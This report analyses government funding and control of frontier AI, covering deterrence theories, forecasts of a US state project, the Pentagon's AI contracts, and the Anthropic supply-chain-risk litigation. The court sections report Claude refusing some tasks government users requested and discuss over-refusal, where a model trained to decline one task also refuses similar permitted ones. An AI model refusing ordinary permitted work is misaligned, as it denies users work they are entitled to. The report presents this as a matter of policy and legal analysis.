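MAIM has a timing problem. Suppose a project needs 12 months to go from automated AI research to superintelligence. If its rival needs eight months to be sure what is happening and another six to prepare an effective attack, the attack would come two months too late. The rival could act earlier on weaker evidence, but might then attack a data centre serving ordinary customers. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections to distinguish such data centres from superintelligence projects, and say that defining the thresholds for action remains a hard problem.

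*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points readers to replies with different views, including a 2025 article by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the changes MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. It also lists a commentary by Michael Mazarr on how to find stability in the competition. The work warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

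It is also hard to tell whether MAIM already exists, as Hendrycks and colleagues claim. They say companies are financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". If rivals were ready to sabotage these projects, one might expect the threat to have slowed them. Defenders of the theory could answer that the projects are not yet dangerous enough to provoke sabotage, or that covert sabotage looks like ordinary training failures. Both answers are plausible, but they make the theory difficult to disprove.

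MAIM depends on states knowing a good deal about one another's projects, but in the race model such knowledge encourages teams to cut back on safety. Sabotage might outweigh this effect by making a reckless sprint pointless, though only if the threat is credible and arrives in time.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions make a race self-defeating. Rivals would have reason to attack the leader. A system powerful enough to defeat any army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive lead would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if its makers did learn to control it, whoever held the system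 could overpower the rest of their own country.

The risk of theft poses another dilemma for the leading state. If rivals can steal its AI research, it pays for their progress, but if they can't, they have a stronger reason to attack.

A state might still race if it thought the alternative was worse. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers the two outcomes equally bad would go ahead. Katzke and Futerman propose reducing the 20% by agreement.

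They describe the choice as a trust dilemma. Each state would prefer that neither raced, but would race if it expected the other to. The table gives their illustrative payoffs for one state.

| | Other state refrains | Other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state refrains | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

The paper's table shows this pattern only if the first number in each pair belongs to the state choosing the column. If it belongs to the state choosing the row, as is usual, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other state did.

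Let *p* be the chance that the other state refrains. Restraint is worth 10*p*, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* exceeds about 11%. On these numbers, even fairly poor inspections could support a treaty.

The result depends heavily on how much winning alone is worth. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, a state would need to be more than 50% confident in its rival. If it were worth 12, racing would always be the better choice. People who disagree about a treaty may therefore disagree mainly about whether a lone winner could control its system and avoid a war.

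Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary halt. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that would trigger a halt, and that without inspections each side would suspect the other of cheating. Katzke and Futerman think inspections could work because a superintelligence project would need huge, visible data centres and would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI.

Telling dangerous projects from civilian ones looks harder than spotting the data centres, because commercial developers train frontier systems for ordinary customers, and the same buildings may host both kinds of work. Katzke and Futerman note that their plan would be harder to carry out if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute.

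In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that restraint can serve a state's own interests, using a mathematical model in which self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

None of this defeats the whole case for public funding. Katzke and Futerman object to a race for superintelligence but say that a state can pursue a general technological lead without one. For example, a government could pay to protect existing models from theft without starting a faster training project. This could still alarm rivals if they saw it as preparation for a race.

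### Independence for a middle power

Countries such as Britain and South Korea have a different reason to fund AI development. They have little chance of overtaking the American and Chinese leaders, but their armed forces, hospitals and banks may come to depend on foreign AI. They argue that a supplier or its government could cut off access or attach conditions to it. Domestic companies may be too small to build a substitute on their own, and public money could help them do so.

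Governments may restrict exports of frontier AI models. In November 2026 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported that China had proposed rules to do so.

For a middle power, a domestic system works like insurance against losing access to foreign ones. Suppose losing access for a year would cost a country €20 billion and has a 2% chance of happening in any year. The expected loss is €400 million a year, so a fallback system that prevented three-quarters of the damage would be worth up to €300 million a year. That could justify a modest national model and some reserve chips, but not spending €10 billion a year trying to match the frontier.

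A fallback system well behind the frontier also avoids much of the danger of a race, because it adds no serious contender and a superpower would have little reason to sabotage it. But it needs regular updates. An old model might still translate documents and sort medical records but be useless against cyberattacks designed by a newer one.

A country that funded a national model would probably still depend on foreign chips. Hendrycks and colleagues propose chips that need regular electronic authorisation to keep running, so that smuggled ones would eventually stop working. If exporters adopted this system, a foreign government could shut down the national model without access to its weights.

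Several cheaper measures offer some protection. A government could store copies of open models, train staff to adapt them, and buy from suppliers in more than one country. Allies could also share the cost of a larger system, but each would then depend on its partners for access. Hendrycks and colleagues say policymakers have shown less interest in an international consortium than in a national project.

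## How likely a large state-funded project is

Forecasts about governments and frontier AI often fail to distinguish three outcomes. A government might fund some frontier work, fund a large share of it (say, a quarter of what a leading developer spends on its next model), or run a state project, in which it both funds and directs the building of a frontier system.

Governments already pay for some frontier work, for example through the Pentagon's prototype contracts and the Gulf states' shareholdings. There is no public evidence that any government pays for a large share of a leading developer's costs or runs a state project at the frontier. The Abu Dhabi and Swiss models described earlier fell short of the frontier.

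A government can also direct work without paying for it, for instance through a law that lets officials halt a privately funded training run.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known prediction of a state project is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028. He presented this mainly as a forecast, though he also thought a government project was the only sane option.

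In his account, models keep improving until leading scientists, executives and officials agree that AGI is close. An alarming event then prompts the US government to act, perhaps a model hacking critical systems or helping novices make biological weapons, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories. The government takes charge because, in his view, no start-up can protect model weights from a determined intelligence service, and no chief executive should command what amounts to the country's most powerful weapon. He also thinks that competing companies would be unable to slow down together after a worrying safety test, and that only a government could negotiate and enforce limits on other countries' projects.

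He thought the developers might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies, more or less voluntarily. He did not expect the army to take over their offices, but he did expect a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, and the project to build a trillion-dollar computing cluster.

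Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2028, so the lack of such a project in December 2026 does not refute it. He expected the US government to do very little and then a great deal, as it had with the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a $6,000 grant, and the full-scale effort began only in December 1941.

Some of what he expected has happened. He thought officials would start taking the subject very seriously around 2026 or 2027. During the Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth warned that he could invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry. In October, President Trump chose his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Fortune's *Trump names national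 intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

So far, though, the US administration has mostly tried to supervise the companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) describes a White House meeting on 3 December with six companies that had signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December and to aim for a board-level review by the end of January. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that when the Justice Department announced its own task force in November, the attorney general said development would "continue to be powered by American innovators". The leading laboratories have not merged, and Congress has not appropriated trillions of dollars for a computing cluster.

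The weakest step in Aschenbrenner's argument is probably the inference from AI's military importance to a government takeover. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds his premises about computing power, AGI and military competition believable but disputes that conclusion. A government that badly needs a technology can buy it or regulate its makers instead of taking them over.

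### What forecasters expect

The most careful forecast comes from *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025), which reports a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system to make AI research on algorithms ten times faster, called AIR-10 in the paper. They assumed that someone would develop this system in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

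The average answer was 34%, with a 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The policy experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Participants thought the most likely form was a consortium of laboratories (14%), followed by a single private contractor (9%), a government laboratory (4%), nationalisation during development (4%) and legal compulsion of a company (3%). They gave a 46% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project if there was one.

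The table compares this with other published forecasts. A dated figure may have changed since.

| Event | Who gave the forecast | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A US government-led project builds the first AIR-10, if it appears in the US by 2035 | 11 workshop participants | 2025 | 34% |
| A government project develops "transformative AI" | Metaculus forecasters | 2025 | 13% |
| The group that develops the first AGI is part of a government project | 90 Metaculus forecasters | October 2024 | 10% |
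| The group that develops the first AGI is part of a nationalised organisation | 69 Metaculus forecasters | December 2024 | 12% |
| The US government takes control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 82 Metaculus forecasters | October 2025 | 20% |
| The US government takes operational control of any private AI company or project before 2030 | Kalshi traders | April 2026 | 34% to 43% |

Metaculus combines many people's forecasts, and Kalshi is a market where people bet on events. Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite the 13% figure. The two figures about the first AGI come from *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021) and a near-identical question, both on Metaculus. Forecasters gave nationalisation a slightly higher probability than a government project, which is odd because a nationalised developer would normally be a government project. Different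 people answered the two questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

The 20% comes from Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025). The Kalshi price is harder to use because it fell nine points on 16 April and rose nine on 18 April, and Octagon AI, a service that analyses such markets, found no news to explain either move. Both questions also cover cases very different from a Manhattan Project, such as a takeover of one small company.

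A project could count under any of these questions without government funding. One workshop participant thought a consortium more likely because it might need only coordination, without massive spending by Congress. The 34% is therefore mostly a forecast of whether the government will direct a project, and the chance that it will also fund one should be lower.

Four of the 11 workshop participants thought rapid progress made a state project less likely, because AIR-10 might arrive before officials had a plan. A system that speeds up research inside a laboratory may also attract less attention than one that can design a weapon. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects rapid progress to make the government take AI seriously. Participants' forecasts changed little after discussion.

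*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes events year by year and does not give a probability for a state project. In the scenario, China sends all its new AI chips to one development zone in 2026, and the zone ends up with about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, according to TBPN Digest's summary, *AI 2027 scenario* (2025). This is very different from the Chinese programmes described earlier, with their city vouchers and scattered shareholdings. By 2027, the scenario has the US government in a close partnership with the leading developer and controlling its main decisions about training and release, according to Anderson-Samways and Delaney.

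### Four earlier programmes

Two programmes from the 1980s are closer in subject to a large state-funded AI project than the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative aimed to build intelligent machines for the US military, including a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. Japan's Fifth Generation project tried to build a new kind of computer for logical reasoning.

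| Programme | Cost as a share of national output | Who had the expertise beforehand | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | 0.4% at its peak | University physicists, including refugees from Europe, and industrial firms | Working bombs in 1945 |
| Apollo, 1961–1972 | 0.8% at its peak, for all of NASA | Government rocket engineers and aerospace companies | Moon landing in 1969 |
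| Strategic Computing Initiative, 1983–1993 | About 0.002% on average | Universities and computer companies | Better parallel computers and some useful planning software, but not the intelligent machines it promised |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | Less than 0.002% on average | A government laboratory and electronics companies, which lent researchers | Working prototypes that found almost no commercial use |

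The figures for the first two come from *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). The figures for the computing programmes are rough averages that spread total budgets of about $1 billion and a little over ¥50 billion evenly over ten years. Peak spending on these programmes would be somewhat higher, but still far below that of the first two.

These four cases can't show that big programmes succeed and small ones fail, because the two large programmes also had a clear physical goal, and everyone could tell when they had reached it. Nobody knew how to build an intelligent machine in 1983, and another $100 billion might not have helped. The four are also not a random sample, because people remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo for having worked. Even if they were, two successes out of four would give a 95% confidence interval for the success rate of about 7% to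 93%.

The cases are even weaker evidence of whether a government will start a project, since the list leaves out every time one considered a crash programme and decided against it. Anderson-Samways and Delaney did somewhat better by collecting 35 American innovations and recording whether the government led each one. It led 78% of very expensive projects, 63% of ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% of technologies with both civilian and harmful uses, 40% of technologies that spread through the whole economy, and 23% of important past AI systems. Frontier AI belongs in all five groups. Weighting them equally gives 59%, with an interval of 21% to 88%, so much of the answer depends on which group seems most comparable. The government did not nationalise a private project halfway through in any of the 35 cases.

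The biggest difference from the 1940s is that the experts now work for wealthy companies with paying customers. Few physicists in 1942 could have earned more by selling atomic energy to the public. The economist Sebastien Laye notes in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025) that nearly all the leading teams came out of Google DeepMind or OpenAI. He proposes copying the American programme that sped up Covid vaccines, in which the government coordinated and paid while companies did the work. Laye also claims that the workshop "confirmed" that a new Manhattan Project was not feasible, which is hard to reconcile with the workshop's 34% figure.

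### What an American project could train

Berg and Ho estimated, for the research group Epoch AI, how large a training run a state-funded project could manage. They started with NASA's peak share of national output, which would be about $244 billion a year in today's economy. They assumed three years of spending at that level, with 80% of the money going to hardware and computation per dollar rising 30% a year. A training run that used all the project's chips for 100 days at 40% of their maximum speed could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

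Their main estimate is a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4 and 500 times that of the largest known run in mid-2025. As a check, they added up the Nvidia chips that American buyers were on course to own by then, equivalent to about 27 million H100s. Pooling these would allow about 3 × 10²⁹ operations.

The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply that power by giving the project first claim on 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity that companies already planned to install in 2027.

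The date no longer holds because the calculation assumed spending would begin in 2025. Berg and Ho did not predict a project, and they noted several ways one could fall short. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, a huge order could push up prices, and developers need time for smaller experiments before attempting a very large run. More computation also doesn't guarantee a proportionally better model.

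If the US government spent the same share of national output on AI as it once spent on Apollo, its budget would be about a third of what four technology companies alone planned to invest in 2026. That would make it a large additional customer, but its distinctive contribution would be to pool chips that rival companies now hold separately. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute and bring progress forward by about a year. Pooling would require control over the companies as well as a budget.

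### Pressures towards a project

A disaster blamed on a private laboratory could change the politics of a state-funded project within weeks. One workshop participant thought a sudden disaster could lead to nationalisation, while another doubted that progress would catch the government by surprise. The 2026 accord already covers the danger of models entering computer systems in unexpected ways, so officials are thinking about such events. But an incident might lead to a ban, an inspector or a liability law instead of a government laboratory.

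**Rivalry.** RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, tested the effect of rivalry with China in an exercise described in *Infinite Potential*. In the scenario, China had started a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct support. Participants concentrated on finding out what was happening in both countries, building the government's capacity to understand it, and setting terms for working with the companies. These steps could lead to a large state-funded project but fall well short of one.

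Rivalry with China has recently increased support for trade restrictions, which cost far less than a state project. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of both parties pushed to add tighter controls on chip exports to the annual defence policy bill.

If shortages of power stations and chips become the main limit on frontier AI, money alone will not secure enough of either, and the government can decide whose orders are filled first. Developers might accept some official direction in return for priority. Alternatively, faster permits might give them most of what they want.

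**Loan guarantees.** Some developers still spend much more than they earn. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029, and that xAI lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025. If investors stopped funding such losses, a developer could ask the government to guarantee its loans, arguing that its failure would benefit China. That could produce the middle outcome, in which the state carries a large share of the cost but does not direct the work.

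### Pressures against

Private investors are still willing to fund frontier AI. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Day (2026), in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*, an opinion piece hostile to the company, puts the sale at $81.3 billion, the largest on record. Day also says that Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion, so it may need much more. As the private industry grows, it becomes harder for the state to absorb. *Soft nationalization*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the United States has never nationalised anything like an industry with over $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, and predicts that government control will tighten gradually instead.

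A state project on Apollo's scale would also need funding from Congress, which by early December had not funded even the Pentagon's much smaller request for data centres. The November 2026 elections made agreement harder. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats will have a 56–44 majority in the Senate and at least 259 seats in the House, while President Trump keeps his veto. A large project would therefore need Democratic votes and would be hard to fund without Trump's support.

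Many Democrats want to slow AI down. *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* (Heffernan, 2026) describes two of their bills in detail, though it strongly opposes both. One would stop construction of large AI data centres, whoever owns them, until Congress passed a list of protections, including a ban on subsidies for the sites. The other would pause all AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department issued safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. The training run that Berg and Ho describe would use 20,000 times the 10²⁵ threshold.

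Neither bill is close to becoming law. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that supporters would need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, and 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House to override a veto. He expects more from measures that both parties already like, such as requiring companies to protect their weights from theft before they train more powerful models. If that requirement worked, it would remove one of Aschenbrenner's main reasons for a state project.

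The public is unlikely to favor a project meant to win an AI race. Wiblin cites polling in which 67% of Americans said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, and four in five wanted to keep safety rules even if they slowed development. But people who dislike the AI companies may not object to public ownership. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), a left-wing journalist calls for a takeover, arguing that oligarchs should not control such a dangerous technology. Free-market groups such as the R Street Institute oppose nationalization just as firmly (*The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). A project that promised to restrain AI might therefore find more support than one that promised to win a race, though it would require a different president or a change of mind from the current one.

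### An estimate and what would change it

A US state project has perhaps a 5% chance of happening by the end of 2028. The Metaculus figure of 20% for any government takeover is a reasonable starting point, but it includes takeovers of small companies and control without funding, and it predates the new Congress. The government paying a large share of a leading developer's costs without directing its work seems about twice as likely as a state project, because it would take only one big company in financial trouble.

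The chance by 2035 is higher. The 34% falls to 24% if half of the workshop's consortium cases involve no substantial public money and legal compulsion is excluded. Multiplying that by a 70% chance that AIR-10 appears in the United States by then gives about 17%. Both adjustments are guesses, and the figure leaves out state projects that start but fail to reach AIR-10 first.

People disagree about these odds partly because they define such a project differently. *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, a question on the forecasting site Manifold, turns Aschenbrenner's prediction into three tests: at least 200 core researchers at a secure location, a project mainly concerned with national security, and a trillion dollars spent on compute. A project could transform the industry and still fail the last test. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini's *US or China has created a public AI "Manhattan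 Project"* has a lower threshold, requiring either a single project of at least $10 billion or the nationalisation of a laboratory worth that much. It excludes grants spread among many researchers, so the Genesis Mission would not qualify.

The clearest sign of a coming project would be a budget line and staff for training a general-purpose model from scratch. An order under the Defense Production Act that moved chips from several companies to one site would be stronger evidence than another large request for data centres. So would a contract that let officials start and stop a developer's training runs, or a sudden increase in security clearances for its researchers. A confirmed Chinese programme of the kind in RAND's exercise should at least double the estimate for 2028.

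Other events would make a large state-funded project less likely. If the accord's auditors are at work in 2027 and Congress passes rules on security and incident reporting, officials will have less reason to run a laboratory themselves. Steady profits would make the leading developers less likely to ask for guarantees. Official silence would be weaker evidence against a project, since the Manhattan Project stayed hidden from most of Congress. But a modern version would have trouble hiding several gigawatts of electricity demand and the disappearance of a few hundred well-known researchers.

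## Who controls a system that the state pays for or uses

In a state project, the government would decide when to train a model and would keep the result. Most governments that use frontier AI today buy it from a company instead, and paying for a system does not determine who controls it. Control means the ability to decide what a system is trained to do, what people may use it for, and whether it runs. Different parties can hold these powers. For example, a developer might decide in training which requests a model will refuse, and a ministry might then decide whether the model runs on its computers.

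### Four means of control

Ownership gives the broadest control, because owners appoint the managers who plan the training and write the terms of sale. A small stake, such as the one US officials have discussed, gives a government much less control, because other shareholders can outvote it unless its shares carry special rights.

A contract divides control between the buyer and the developer. It can require the developer to adapt a model to a particular job, and it can include usage restrictions, which forbid certain uses of the model even if they are legal. The practical weakness of these restrictions is that the developer has to find out about a breach, and by then the forbidden use has already happened.

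A state can use legal compulsion to get what it could not get from a company through negotiation. How much it can compel depends on the law and on whether the company can ask an independent court to stop the order.

Technical access covers who holds the weights, who hosts the model and who supplies updates. A supplier can change or cut off a model that it hosts, but not a copy that the customer runs. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security customers. Anthropic hands over the model, and the Pentagon and its cloud contractors test it before anyone uses it. After that, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic can update it only by training a new model, and the Pentagon decides when to install the new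 version.

Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was therefore only a contractual limit. But a supplier that cannot access a model it has delivered still has some influence over it. A model that has learned to refuse certain requests will keep refusing them until someone retrains or replaces it. The supplier can also withhold the next version, which matters because models go out of date quickly.

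### The July 2025 contracts

The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI involved much more than buying software. The Pentagon's digital and AI office said in its announcement that it wanted to use the companies' "technology and talent" (CDAO, 2025). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

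Each company agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included fighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. All four contracts also had a clause under which the company and the Pentagon would share data with each other.

The Intercept reported that the companies also had to run "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to predict the dangers of their own future models. According to the contracts, this would help the Pentagon avoid strategic surprise. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, called the reasoning dubious. A developer knows the most about its next model, but it also has a commercial interest in how dangerous that model sounds.

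One request in the documents directly concerns training. The Pentagon asked OpenAI for a special version of its technology with "minimal refusal rates", The Intercept (2026) reported. There are good reasons to want this. A bomb-disposal team, for example, needs a model that will discuss explosives. But a model that seldom refuses is also more likely to follow an improper order. The request does not show what OpenAI delivered.

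These terms gave the Pentagon early knowledge of new models and a say in the prototypes it paid for. The published passages do not give it a say in the companies' general training runs, but the redacted ones might. Biddle found that the Pentagon also expected the companies to help shape how the armed forces use the technology. If it relies on their engineers for this, it gives up some of its own control.

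### The agreements for classified networks

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements extended this work to secret and top secret networks. DW names seven of the companies that signed: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection. Anthropic was not among them. SpaceX had merged with xAI, the developer of Grok. The Pentagon said it would deploy the companies' AI for "lawful operational use".

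According to SiliconANGLE (2026), it was unclear which products the agreements covered. The choice of products affects who has control, because Reflection and Nvidia both work on open models, which the Pentagon could retrain without asking the developer.

A promise to stay within the law rules out only what the law, as lawyers interpret it, prohibits. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal in late February and soon changed the wording. The original limit on surveillance mentioned only "private information", which would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that anyone can buy from data brokers. The amended contract also covers commercially acquired data (Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal*, 2026). OpenAI argued that its safeguards went further than Anthropic's (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety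 Exceeds Anthropic’s*).

Two former defense officials doubted that the new limits would hold. A former Pentagon official told The Intercept (2026) that a ban on "intentional" surveillance would be easy to get around, since an agency can collect Americans' data while looking for something else. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted OpenAI's suggestion that the contract kept its tools away from military spy agencies. Carson is not a neutral source, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

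### "All lawful uses"

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, which barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations.

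Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet reliably run lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so requiring use to be "lawful" was too weak a limit. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon mainly argued that elected leaders and the officers under them should decide how to fight, within the law, and that a company should have no veto. It also worried about reliability in combat. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. A commander under attack has no time to make that call, though Anthropic may have meant the arrangement as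 flexibility.

Both arguments have some force, though they partly address different points. A seller can reasonably decline to supply a product for jobs it thinks the product will do badly, and the buyer can answer that it is better placed to judge the job. The two could agree on a load limit for a truck and both know what it meant, but a limit on a language model is harder to define, because training the model to refuse one task can make it refuse similar tasks that nobody meant to forbid, and neither side can list those in advance.

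On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then said that if Anthropic still refused by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to serve without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

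President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products about an hour before the deadline, but gave the Pentagon and some other users six months to phase them out. Hegseth also announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The air war on Iran began the next day, and the Pentagon kept using Claude to support it, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

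On 3 March, Hegseth signed two formal supply-chain risk designations, each under a different law. Such a designation bars a supplier's products from specified government contracts, and officials had mostly reserved it for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic's contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity threatened far more, because cloud companies and many of Anthropic's other customers also work for the military. A state that buys little from a company can still put great pressure on it by threatening its other customers.

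### The California ruling

Anthropic had to bring two lawsuits because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation in March. The D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the other in April. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces the D.C. Circuit's order.

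Lin's final ruling, on 27 August, almost entirely favored Anthropic. The designation before her rested on 10 U.S.C. 3252, a law about hostile interference with military systems. She found that the law covers covert sabotage, not open insistence on a contract term. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models. It argued instead that it could no longer trust Anthropic, mainly because of the company's public criticism. Lin ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech, and had denied it a chance to respond before they acted.

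Lin also thought the government had contradicted itself. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before he declared it a risk, and agencies later discussed working with the company on Mythos, its model with advanced cyber abilities. The government conceded that no law authorised Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order had violated the separation of powers, and stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

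Joel Thayer argues against Lin's decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). His institute is close to the administration, and he filed a brief on the government's side. He agrees that invoking "national security" should not end judicial review, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

An article in Lawfare argues the opposite, that the government "doesn't need extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". Ordinary procurement law would have let the Pentagon end the contract and buy elsewhere. The Pentagon replied in court that ending the contract would not keep Claude out of products from its other contractors. This concern is serious because Claude had reached classified networks through Palantir. But Lin noted that Michael's original memo did not mention it and that existing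 rules already seem to cover subcontractors.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The other designation rested on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk.

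MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* summarises the two episodes that the majority relied on. Claude had refused some tasks that government users requested, and Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", and that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a weapon system relying on Claude would "fail to engage".

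The California order makes both episodes look less serious. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention encountered the refusals while using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. As for the operation, an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the use of Claude, and Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. These facts weaken the evidence, but the worry remains because a commander needs the model to work at the critical moment, and a later explanation wouldn't help.

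Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and never meant it for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

### Why the courts disagreed

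| | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the law require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
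| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was notice after the decision enough? | No | Yes |

The wording of the laws explains the first part of the disagreement. An engineer who trains a model to decline certain tasks has not subverted anything on an adversary's behalf, but has arguably manipulated how the model works. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does to a product's function and ignored the supplier's reasons. The majority did not claim that Lin had misread the law she applied, and according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it did not dispute her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive.

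The two rulings do conflict on the Constitution. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech, but they disagreed about whether the statements had caused the designation. This may be partly because they were judging different things. Lin was also considering the president's post and Hegseth's commercial ban, which were full of anger at the company's views, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a formal procurement decision. The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw no reason the Pentagon could not have warned Anthropic first, while the D.C. Circuit gave weight to the war that began within days.

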